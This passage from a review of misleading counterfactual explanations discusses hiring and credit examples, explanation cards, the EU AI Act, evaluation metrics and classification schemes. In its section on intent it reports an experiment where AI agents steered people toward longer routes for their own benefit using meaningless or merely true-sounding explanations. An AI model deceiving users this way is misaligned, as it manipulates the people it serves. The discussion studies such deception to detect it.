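$$l<x_0<u\qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x)\,<\,t\,\le\,f\big(x+(x_C-x_0)\big)\ \text{ for all } l<x<u$$

Everyone in this box gets a rejection now but would get the favourable decision after making the same change. For the hiring applicant, the box contains people with 3 years of experience, a mark of 6 or 7, and at least 2 years in the job. A friend with a mark of 5 is outside it and would score only 19 even with an extra year.

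### Reading the regions from a decision tree

Günther and colleagues compute the boxes from decision trees. Suppose a tree reproduces the hiring model's decisions, and the path to the applicant's counterfactual consists of these tests:

- experience is more than 3.5 years
- experience is at most 8.5 years
- the mark is more than 5.5
- time in the job is more than 1.5 years

Every record that passes these tests reaches the same leaf and gets an invitation, so the tests set the limits of the box.

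To build the box around the input, the method starts with the leaf that contains the applicant's present record. Suppose this leaf covers at most 3.5 years of experience, a mark of at most 7.5 and more than 1.5 years in the job. The method then shifts the counterfactual's leaf back by the recommended change, here one year, so that it covers 2.5 to 7.5 years of experience. The overlap between the first leaf and the shifted one contains people who are rejected now but would be invited with one more year of experience. It covers 3 years of experience, marks of 6 and 7, and at least 2 years in the job, as before.

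This takes almost no computation, however many features there are, because the method uses only two paths. But the result can be too cautious, since neighbouring leaves may also lead to an invitation. For example, someone with 5 years of experience, a mark of 5 and 2 years in the job scores 21 but is outside the box. The paper gives no comparable method for other kinds of model. It includes a random forest of 20 trees only to illustrate a model that violates all three assumptions.

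### Two example cards

The main example uses a decision tree trained on the South German Credit data, a set of loan records from the Deutschmark era. The model refuses an applicant with no savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. According to the card, this works as long as the savings are above 100 DM and the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants may alter the decision. Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings would, according to the card, receive the same refusal and advice.

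The condition about the checking account is the most valuable part. Someone who opens a savings account may well open a checking account too, and nothing in the original explanation suggests that this could matter. Opening the checking account resembles the hiring applicant's change of job.

If a path contains no test on housing, then housing makes no difference as long as the applicant meets the path's other conditions. Housing may still matter elsewhere in the tree, so a reader who is told only that it makes no difference could wrongly conclude that the bank never considers it.

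A second card concerns a decision tree that predicts income from Californian census data. The counterfactual is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The card limits this advice to people whose education does not exceed a master's degree, so someone who went on to a doctorate might lose the favourable prediction, as might the hiring applicant who waits until they have 9 years of experience. The limit shows only that a doctorate is outside the leaf, so the provider would have to run the model to find out what it predicts for someone with a doctorate.

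Neither card lists other routes to the favourable decision. A hiring card of the same design would include warnings to the applicant about the 9-year figure and about changing jobs, but would omit the fact that two more marks would also be enough. Adding the results of the fourth check would fix this.

### When a counterfactual is uninformative

Günther and colleagues also prove that the added conditions affect whether a counterfactual is informative. As in their 2025 work, an explanation is informative if it makes the set of models that the reader still considers possible less able to match random labels. Here the reader knows only that the score is continuous and lies between 0 and 1. A counterfactual without a region of stability is then uninformative for the same reason as the weak counterfactuals in the 2025 work. For any labels on a finite sample of records, some continuous model fits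 both the labels and the counterfactual.

Adding monotonicity for the counterfactual alone doesn't help, because it fixes the decision only along a single line from the counterfactual, and a random sample from a continuous distribution almost never contains a point on that line. A box has positive volume, so the sampled records may all fall inside it and all have the unfavourable label. No model that fits the card can match those labels, so the card is informative.

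For a continuous model, if a counterfactual scores strictly above the threshold, the score stays above it throughout some box around the counterfactual, although the box may be tiny. An explanation therefore becomes informative when the provider states the box's limits. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that a tiny box would be useless in practice, so they want cards to give its size.

But like the earlier results, the theorem is a poor guide to what helps an applicant. A guarantee that more experience never hurts would be uninformative in the theorem's sense, yet it would show that the hiring applicant can safely wait longer. The theorem also assumes that features are continuous. If employers record experience in whole years, many real applicants may be on the line.

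### Untested on users, and the argument from the AI Act

Nobody seems to have tested explanation cards on users. Günther and colleagues leave user testing to future work, including the question of whether the cards reduce misinterpretation. The nearest evidence is VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, in which people understood ranges better than single values. But a card is longer than a range and contains several conditions, and readers may skip or misread some of them.

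The legal case for the cards rests on two articles of the EU AI Act. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, high-risk systems must be transparent enough for deployers, who use them professionally, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Where applicable, the instructions for use must include information that helps deployers do this. According to the Commission's *Article 86* page, people adversely affected by certain high-risk decisions have a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

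Günther and colleagues argue that a card could serve both purposes. A company that sells a credit model could supply cards to a bank, which could use them when writing to refused applicants. In 2025, Günther and colleagues had been more critical of explanations without such additions, finding it hard to imagine that they could be appropriate under the Act.

The argument is stronger for Article 13 than for Article 86, because a bank that knows the limits of an explanation can interpret it better. Article 86 requires an explanation of the main elements of the decision, which a card may not identify. The bank that refused a 65-year-old mostly because of age could issue an accurate card about debt and income without revealing this.

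Neither article mentions counterfactuals, and much will depend on technical standards that are still being prepared. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, citing delays to those standards as one reason. Article 13 will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027.

### What running the model cannot reveal

Backward advice can pass the checks. For the applicant with 9 years of experience and a mark of 6, "one year less" is valid, and the applicant would still be invited with as little as 4 years. The employer needs other information to know that this change is impossible.

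The checks also cannot detect errors by the world standard. Suppose two employers use the same hiring formula, but practising for the first employer's test teaches skills that people need in the job, while practising for the second's teaches only how to pass. Every possible record gets the same score from both employers, so no number of runs could show that "two more marks" is good advice at the first and useless at the second.

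Causal knowledge can help distinguish misleading explanations from others. If an employer knows that its test repeats the same questions every year, it can infer that memorising the answers raises the mark without improving anyone's work. This inference requires no extra resources, but it is only as reliable as the employer's understanding of the test.

Outcome data can replace some of that knowledge. The employer could offer coaching for the test to a random half of its rejected applicants and compare how well the two halves later do the job. The choice must be random because people who choose to practise may be more motivated than those who don't. Detecting a rise in the share of suitable people from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 people in each half, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level. The employer would also have to hire everyone in both halves, whatever their scores,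 because it can't observe the job performance of people it rejects.

Researchers can avoid that expense with synthetic data. They write the equations that generate the records, so they know which features affect the outcome and can compare these with the features in the explanations. Wilming and colleagues used this approach to expose the problem with suppressor variables. Such a test can show that a method is prone to an error, but not whether a particular explanation of a real employer's model contains one.

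### Questions for readers

False beliefs are in the reader's mind, so finding them requires asking readers. Xuan and colleagues provide a format in which people judge statements as true, false or impossible to infer from the explanation. For example, the hiring applicant could judge a pair of statements after reading the explanation "With 4 years of experience instead of 3, you would have been invited".

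| | Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the explanation | With 4 years of experience, the same mark and the same time in the current job, the applicant would have been invited. | True |
| Not stated | If the applicant gains the extra year by moving to another firm and gets the same mark, this model will invite them. | Cannot infer |

The first statement tests whether the reader has understood the explanation, including the condition that everything else stays the same. A reader who answers the first correctly but answers "true" to the second has understood the explanation and still been misled.

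The statement about influential features that Xuan and colleagues used may have been true, but the second statement here is false of the model. The third check showed that moving to another firm gives a score of 17, so anyone who answers "true" holds a false belief. The fourth check supplies a similar statement, "A better mark alone would not have been enough", which is also false of the model and cannot be inferred.

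The wording of the survey questions can distort the results. A question about moving to another firm may alert readers to a danger they had not considered. It would be safer to ask readers first what they would do over the next year, and only then show the statements. Xuan and colleagues refined their questions with 12 researchers at their own centre, then tried the survey on 15 people from Prolific before the main study.

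The test also needs a comparison group that learns of the rejection but receives no explanation, like the one Tešić and Hahn used. If 40% of that group also think that moving is harmless, the explanation did not create the belief in a similar share of its readers, although it failed to correct it. An alternative is to ask readers to predict the model's decisions on new cases, as in tests of simulatability, provided that the cases include someone who has moved to another firm.

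### Why metrics and ratings miss false beliefs

Questionnaires are slow, and researchers usually compare algorithms using metrics that a computer can calculate. In a Bielefeld University study, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these metrics with human ratings.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparsity | How many features change |
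| Proximity | The total size of the changes |
| Closeness to the training data | The average distance from the counterfactual to the five nearest training records |
| Diversity | How independent the changed features are of each other |
| Oracle score | How confidently two separate classifiers put the counterfactual in the desired class |
| Trust score | How much nearer the counterfactual is to its predicted class than to any other |
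| Completeness | How much of the importance of the top five features, as measured by SHAP, belongs to features that change |

The explanations concerned whether mushrooms were edible, people's obesity levels, and heart disease. One algorithm generated them, and the researchers chose 85 that covered the range of metric values. The 167 participants, also from Prolific, each rated 12 explanations. They judged whether the model's prediction was accurate, and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings tended to move together, so the researchers also averaged them into one quality score.

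Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with this quality score. The correlation was 0.31, so the trust score accounted for about 9% of the variation in quality. Diversity correlated negatively with several ratings in the mushroom dataset but positively in the obesity dataset, and no metric correlated significantly with any rating in the heart disease dataset.

Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. However, the paper describes a scale from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no" and does not mention reversing it. Unless the researchers reversed it before the analysis, the preferences run the other way. Either way, the contrast between the two datasets remains.

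They then tried to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the metrics, using five kinds of statistical model. Even the best kind, random forests, had an average $R^2$ of −0.47 on explanations not used in training. This is worse than always guessing the average rating, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.

This result is weaker evidence against the metrics than it looks. Each dataset had only 25 to 30 explanations, too few to fit a model with seven inputs reliably. The researchers acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects. The explanations also received similar ratings, with a standard deviation of 0.22 points in the quality score, so there was little variation to predict.

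Better agreement between metrics and ratings would not help detect false beliefs, because the metrics are calculated from records, training data and models, without any information about the reader. The hiring explanation changes one feature by one year, so its sparsity and proximity are the same whether or not the applicant thinks that moving to another firm is harmless.

Readers who rate an explanation cannot report a mistake they don't know they have made. An applicant who wrongly concludes that only experience matters may find the explanation especially clear and satisfying because of that mistake. None of the five rating questions asked what participants believed about the omitted features.

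Completeness is the most useful of the seven metrics for detecting misleading explanations. If SHAP gave the three hiring features equal importance, "one more year of experience" would have a completeness of one third, a sign that the explanation omits features that matter to the decision. An employer with thousands of explanations could use low completeness to choose which explanations to test on readers.

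## Classifying misleading counterfactual explanations

A good classification of misleading explanations would group cases that need the same fix. An employer needs to replace a false explanation, for example, but may only need to add a sentence to a true one that applicants misread. Researchers have proposed several ways to classify failed explanations, but they don't agree on what "misleading" means.

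### What the existing schemes sort

Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, divide failures into system-specific ones, which come from the model or the explanation method, and user-specific ones, which come from how people interpret a system that works as designed. In their account, a successful explanation needs a model that predicts accurately, a method that explains the model faithfully and meets the user's needs, and a user who understands the result.

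In this classification, an explanation is misleading only if the system is at fault, either because the prediction is wrong or because the explanation is unfaithful to the model. The other system-specific failures are contradictions, such as two methods giving conflicting explanations for the same decision. The user-specific failures are explanations in a format the user did not want, explanations that conflict with an expert's knowledge, and "biased inferences", which are misreadings caused by cognitive biases.

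Xuan and colleagues use "misleading" in almost the opposite sense, for explanations that are faithful to the model but leave things unspecified that readers can easily misconstrue. They also note that definitions in the literature are inconsistent. *Unveiling the Potential of Counterfactuals Explanations in Employability* (2023) calls counterfactuals misleading for another reason: the recommended change may not affect the real outcome if the model is unreliable.

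Hashemi and colleagues use "misleading" more broadly elsewhere in their survey. They imagine a system that wrongly classifies a patient who urgently needs heart surgery as not needing it. A doctor might recognize the explanation as misleading, but the patient could suffer irreversible harm. Such an explanation is neither directly nor indirectly misleading by their definitions, because the decision misleads the patient, rather than advice about a feature.

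Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list the causes of harm separately from the harms. An explanation may be unfaithful, irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, revealing, unnecessary or cherry-picked. The possible harms are wrong decisions, low adoption of AI, privacy breaches, trade secret leaks, manipulation, unfair decisions, and money spent on unneeded explanations. A harm can have several causes. For example, a wrong decision may follow from an unfaithful explanation, or from an accurate one that the reader could not understand. Martens and colleagues call for research on how common and severe each cause and harm is, and on which causes lead to which harms.

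*Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) classifies misleading explanations by intent. A pitfall is a harmful effect that nobody anticipated or intended, while a dark pattern is a deliberate trick.

The table applies these schemes to two errors in the hiring example. In the first, the employer falsely tells the applicant that one more mark would have been enough. In the second, the employer truthfully recommends one more year of experience, which the applicant gets by moving to another firm.

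| Scheme | False advice about the mark | True advice, then a change of job |
|---|---|---|
| Bove and colleagues | Misleading | Biased inference |
| Xuan and colleagues | Not their subject | Misleading |
| Martens and colleagues | Unfaithful, leading to a wrong decision | Probably irrelevant, leading to a wrong decision |
| Ehsan and Riedl | Depends on intent | Depends on intent |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Directly misleading, if wrong amounts count | Indirectly misleading |

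The change of job fits poorly into two of the schemes. "Biased inference" suggests a fault in the applicant's thinking, but it is reasonable to expect an employer to mention an important condition. Martens and colleagues have no category for a clear, accurate explanation from which a reader concludes too much. Their closest category is irrelevance, which includes giving too little detail.

Bove and colleagues' scheme can also class a remedy as a failure. They warn that a set of different counterfactuals may suggest contradictory actions and confuse users, though they accept that variety can also help. But an applicant who wrongly believes that only more experience would have helped needs to hear "one more year of experience, or two more marks".

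However, they sensibly recommend checking that an explanation is faithful before assessing anything else, because developers can do this without involving users. Another scheme, in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), covers only unfairness in explanations but is more practical, because it matches each type of failure with its cause, the signs an auditor can observe, suitable metrics and remedies.

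### Two questions in one distinction

The distinction between directly and indirectly misleading explanations combines two questions: whether the explanation states the falsehood or the reader infers it, and whether the falsehood concerns a named feature or an omitted one. Hashemi and colleagues' definitions cover stated falsehoods about named features and inferred falsehoods about omitted ones, but the other two combinations also occur.

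| | About a named feature | About omitted features |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | "One more mark would have been enough." (directly misleading) | "Gain a year of experience, and the rest of your record will stay the same." (neither) |
| **Inferred** | "The more experience I have, the better." (neither) | "I can safely move to another firm." (indirectly misleading) |

An applicant who believes that more experience is always better may wait too long. The explanation is not directly misleading, because the employer recommended changing the right feature in the right direction. It is not indirectly misleading either, because the false belief is about experience, the feature that the employer named.

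In a counterfactual explanation, "everything else stays the same" is a condition of the comparison, so it cannot be false. It becomes a false claim when an employer turns the comparison into a plan, because the applicant cannot keep everything else the same while carrying it out. An applicant who now has 2 years in a job will have 3 a year from now if they stay, and at most 1 if they move.

This does not harm the applicant who stays, because the model counts only the first two years. It matters more to the borrower who saves part of any pay rise, because a plan that treats the savings as fixed recommends a rise of $25,000 when $10,000 would be enough.

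We could extend the original pair to all four combinations by calling a falsehood direct if it is stated and indirect if it is inferred. Or we could call it direct if it is about a named feature and indirect if it is about an omitted one. The belief that more experience is always better is inferred but is about a named feature, so it is indirect under the first definition and direct under the second.

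The definition of a direct error covers only the wrong feature and the wrong direction. "One more mark would have been enough" has the right feature and direction but the wrong amount, so it does not strictly fit the definition. It still seems reasonable to count it as direct, since an applicant who follows it will be rejected again.

### A fuller scheme

The following scheme is a synthesis that none of the works discussed here proposes, and nobody has tested it. It classifies each false belief by the answers to seven questions.

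| Question | Possible answers | What the answer helps to decide |
|---|---|---|
| How does the falsehood reach the reader? | Stated, inferred | Whether to replace the explanation or add to it |
| Which feature does it concern? | Named, omitted | Which features to vary when running the model |
| What is wrong? | Feature, direction, amount, time | What the correction must contain |
| By which standard? | Model, world | Whether running the model can reveal the error |
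| What is its source? | The search, the model, the provider's choice, the reader's assumptions, later events | Who can prevent it |
| What did the provider know or intend? | Unaware, aware, intended | Whether telling the provider is likely to be enough |
| What is the consequence? | For example wasted effort, a missed route or a missed complaint | How urgent the correction is |

The scheme classifies beliefs because one explanation can create several. An applicant who reads that one more mark would have been enough may believe it, and may also conclude that more experience would not have helped. If both beliefs are false, the explanation is both directly and indirectly misleading.

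To classify a belief, we also need the exact words that the person read. A valid counterfactual describes only the model, so it cannot state anything false about the world. The employer whose model counts fast typing against applicants could truthfully write "you would have been invited if you had typed more slowly". A reader who concludes from this that slow typists do the job better has inferred the falsehood. But if the employer writes "to become a better candidate, type more slowly", the employer has stated the falsehood directly. The search algorithm may have produced the same output in both cases.

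The next table applies five of the questions to nine cases, leaving out intent and consequences.

| Case | Stated or inferred | Feature | What is wrong | Standard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model tells an applicant that a mark of 7 was needed, when it was 8 | Stated | Named | Amount | Model | A reply that nobody checked |
| A method recommends two more late payments | Stated | Named | Direction | World | Probably the model |
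| A plan recommends a $25,000 pay rise and treats savings as fixed | Stated | Omitted | Amount | Model | A search that ignores how salary affects savings |
| People advise a friend to get an office plant to raise his salary | Inferred | Named | Feature | World | Readers who take a predictor for a cause |
| An applicant waits until they have 9 years of experience | Inferred | Named | Amount | Model | A reader who assumes that more is better |
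| A borrower follows advice that a retrained model no longer honours | Inferred | Named | Time | Model | A later change to the model |
| An applicant moves to another firm | Inferred | Omitted | Feature | Model | A reader who assumes that nothing else matters |
| A 65-year-old hears about debt and income, but not about age | Inferred | Omitted | Feature | Model | The bank's choice of explanation |
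| Many people follow advice to get a degree, and the next model rejects everyone with one | Unclear | Named | Time | Unclear | The number of people who followed the advice |

Some of these answers depend on details the explanation leaves out. The applicant who moves to another firm may think time in the job doesn't matter, which is a mistake about the feature. Or they may know it matters but expect the extra year of experience to make up for it, which is a mistake about the amount. A list of the features the model uses would help only in the first case.

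The office plant in Tešić and Hahn's experiment shows why the statement and the feature are worth considering separately. Participants who recommended the plant held a false belief about a named feature, but they had inferred that belief from explanations that described only the system's predictions.

The degree case is hard to classify. The advice would probably have kept working if only one person had followed it, so whether it misled anyone depends on how many other people received it. By the world standard it helped some people, even though it failed by the standard of the new model. The new model also harms people who had a degree all along and hold no false belief, and a scheme that classifies false beliefs does not cover them.

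### The role of intent

The employer's intent doesn't change what the applicant believes. An applicant who moves to another firm loses 3 points whether the employer forgot to mention the condition, never knew about it, or hoped that applicants would fail.

Ehsan and Riedl developed the idea of a pitfall from a study in which people watched robots cross a field of rolling boulders and lava. One robot displayed only unlabelled numbers, which were its estimates of how good each available action was. Participants with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking, even when they could not make sense of them. Participants without that background thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and had not expected either reaction. They point out that a designer who knew about this effect could exploit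 it, which would turn the pitfall into a dark pattern.

These two categories leave out providers that are aware of a problem but do not intend it. Suppose the employer runs its model, discovers that changing jobs lowers the score, and keeps sending the same letter because rewriting it is a nuisance. The employer now anticipates the harm but is not trying to trick anyone. The scheme above therefore has a separate answer for such providers. More providers will be in this position if they start to test their explanations.

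In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou consider providers that knowingly choose a technically correct explanation because it serves their own interests. They exclude explanations that serve users badly by accident. The main motives they identify are avoiding liability, promoting the provider's beliefs and increasing profit. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani study explanations that hide a model's biases and lead people to trust it when they shouldn't. Xuan and colleagues describe these explanations as deliberately misrepresenting the model. An explanation meant to deceive can therefore be true or false, so knowing the intent is not enough to determine how it misleads.

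A provider with good intentions can create the same false belief as a dishonest one. The bank that refused a 65-year-old mostly because of age named debt and income instead, since the applicant could act on those. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked for less. It intentionally leaves out that she would also have got the loan if she had been a man. Both applicants may conclude that their age or sex played no part in the decision, and so see no reason to complain.

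Dishonesty also comes in degrees. *Rethinking Explainable AI* (Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) uses an account that ranks half-truths as the least culpable, followed by withholding information, bullshit and lies. In its experiment, 50 people chose routes on a map, then saw recommendations from AI agents whose explanations were essentially meaningless. The agents promoted typically longer routes for their own benefit. All but six participants changed their choice at least once. One of the two most persuasive agents made only true statements, yet it changed people's choices more than 43% of the time.

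An agent that gave a wrong recommendation without an explicit explanation changed only 10.7% of choices. That agent also showed the routes in a table ranked by speed, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the explanations. But the experiment shows that checking an explanation for false statements is not enough to detect deception.

Intent is also hard to establish. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking in terms of the explanations that the provider's procedure allows and a utility function that measures how desirable each one is. The paper reports that cherry-picked explanations can remain hard to tell from others even if an outside auditor has full access to the procedure. This is not surprising, since a provider can often give an innocent reason for its choice, such as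 that the explanation was short or easy to act on.

Anyone using the scheme should therefore record intent as unknown unless they have evidence beyond the explanation, such as internal messages. They would also be wise to answer the question about intent last, so that suspicion of the provider does not affect their other answers.

Intent matters more for deciding how to respond. An employer that didn't know about a problem may fix it after a complaint, but one that benefits from it probably won't without outside pressure. Still, a lack of intent is not a complete excuse. Ehsan and Riedl argue that designers have a duty to look for pitfalls, and Martens and colleagues support legal proposals to make developers disclose the risks of explanations to regulators in advance.

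### The case for a simple pair

Few employers will answer seven questions about every rejection letter. Two categories are easier to teach and remember, and they can point to different remedies, though whether they do so reliably depends on how we define them.

Defining direct errors by what an explanation states, and indirect errors by what people infer from it, works well for the eight cases the scheme can classify. The three cases with stated falsehoods each need a new explanation. The applicant needs to know that the required mark was 8, the borrower with late payments needs advice that doesn't involve paying late, and the other borrower needs a lower target for the pay rise.

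In the five inferred cases, the provider can keep the explanation and add to it:

- The office plant predicts a higher salary but does not cause one.
- The model invites people with 4 to 8 years of experience, given the same mark and time in the job.
- The advice may stop working if the lender updates its model.
- The applicant must stay in the current job.
- Age was the main reason for the refusal.

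Defining the categories by feature works less well because it groups falsehoods that need different corrections. Of the five falsehoods about named features, three are inferred and need an addition to the explanation, while the other two need a new explanation. Defining the categories by whether a falsehood is stated or inferred fits the words "directly" and "indirectly" better. It also separates falsehoods by the evidence a provider needs, since a provider can check what it stated without involving readers but has to ask them what they inferred.

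The main objection is that having only two categories hides differences that matter in practice. The false claim about a mark of 7 and the recommendation to pay late are both direct errors. Running the model once would expose the false claim, but the late-payment advice would pass that test if the model does favour late payments. A company that takes "direct" to mean "the model gives a different answer" would keep sending such advice. At a minimum, the company should also record whether the explanation is wrong by the model standard or the world standard.

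Classifying errors only as direct or indirect also reveals little about their causes. If a lender's records show 500 indirect errors, the lender knows that its letters need more information, but not whether to add ranges, expiry dates or warnings about causation. The two categories are therefore good enough for deciding what to do with a single letter, but a lender that wants to prevent future errors needs the fuller scheme.

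### What agreement between raters would show

A classification is of little use if two people applying it to the same case reach different answers. The usual test is to have people classify the same cases independently, then compare their answers. Neither Bove and colleagues nor Martens and colleagues report such a test of their schemes.

Some agreement will occur by chance, so researchers often use a measure called Cohen's kappa:

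$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each category. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

The eight cases show how badly the original pair could perform. Suppose one rater calls every stated falsehood direct, and another calls every falsehood about a named feature direct. The first rater finds three direct errors and the second finds five. They agree on only four of the eight cases, so $p_o$ is 0.5. The agreement expected by chance is

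$$p_e=\tfrac38\times\tfrac58+\tfrac58\times\tfrac38\approx0.47$$

and kappa is about 0.06. Both raters have applied a reasonable reading of the definition without making a mistake, yet they agree barely more often than chance. A random sample of real explanations would probably contain fewer awkward cases and give a higher figure.

Correcting for chance matters most when one category is much more common. If two raters each label 95% of errors indirect without looking at the cases, they will still agree on about 90% of them, because $0.95^2+0.05^2=0.905$.

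The fuller scheme has clearer questions, but more of them. If raters agree on each question 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will give identical answers to all seven in only 48% of cases ($0.9^7$). Researchers should therefore report agreement for each question separately, because low agreement on one would show which definition to rewrite or drop.

High agreement between raters would show that people can apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories are correct or useful. Two raters may both assume that no applicant would think of changing jobs, and so agree that a letter is harmless when it would mislead many of its readers. Researchers could instead give the raters each letter and its readers' answers to questions about what it implies. The raters would then classify beliefs that readers actually held, instead of guessing at them.

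Testing whether the categories are useful requires a different experiment. Researchers could give some readers corrections chosen by the category of each error, give others a general warning of similar length, and compare how many false beliefs remain in each group. If the general warning worked just as well, there would be little reason to classify errors before correcting them.
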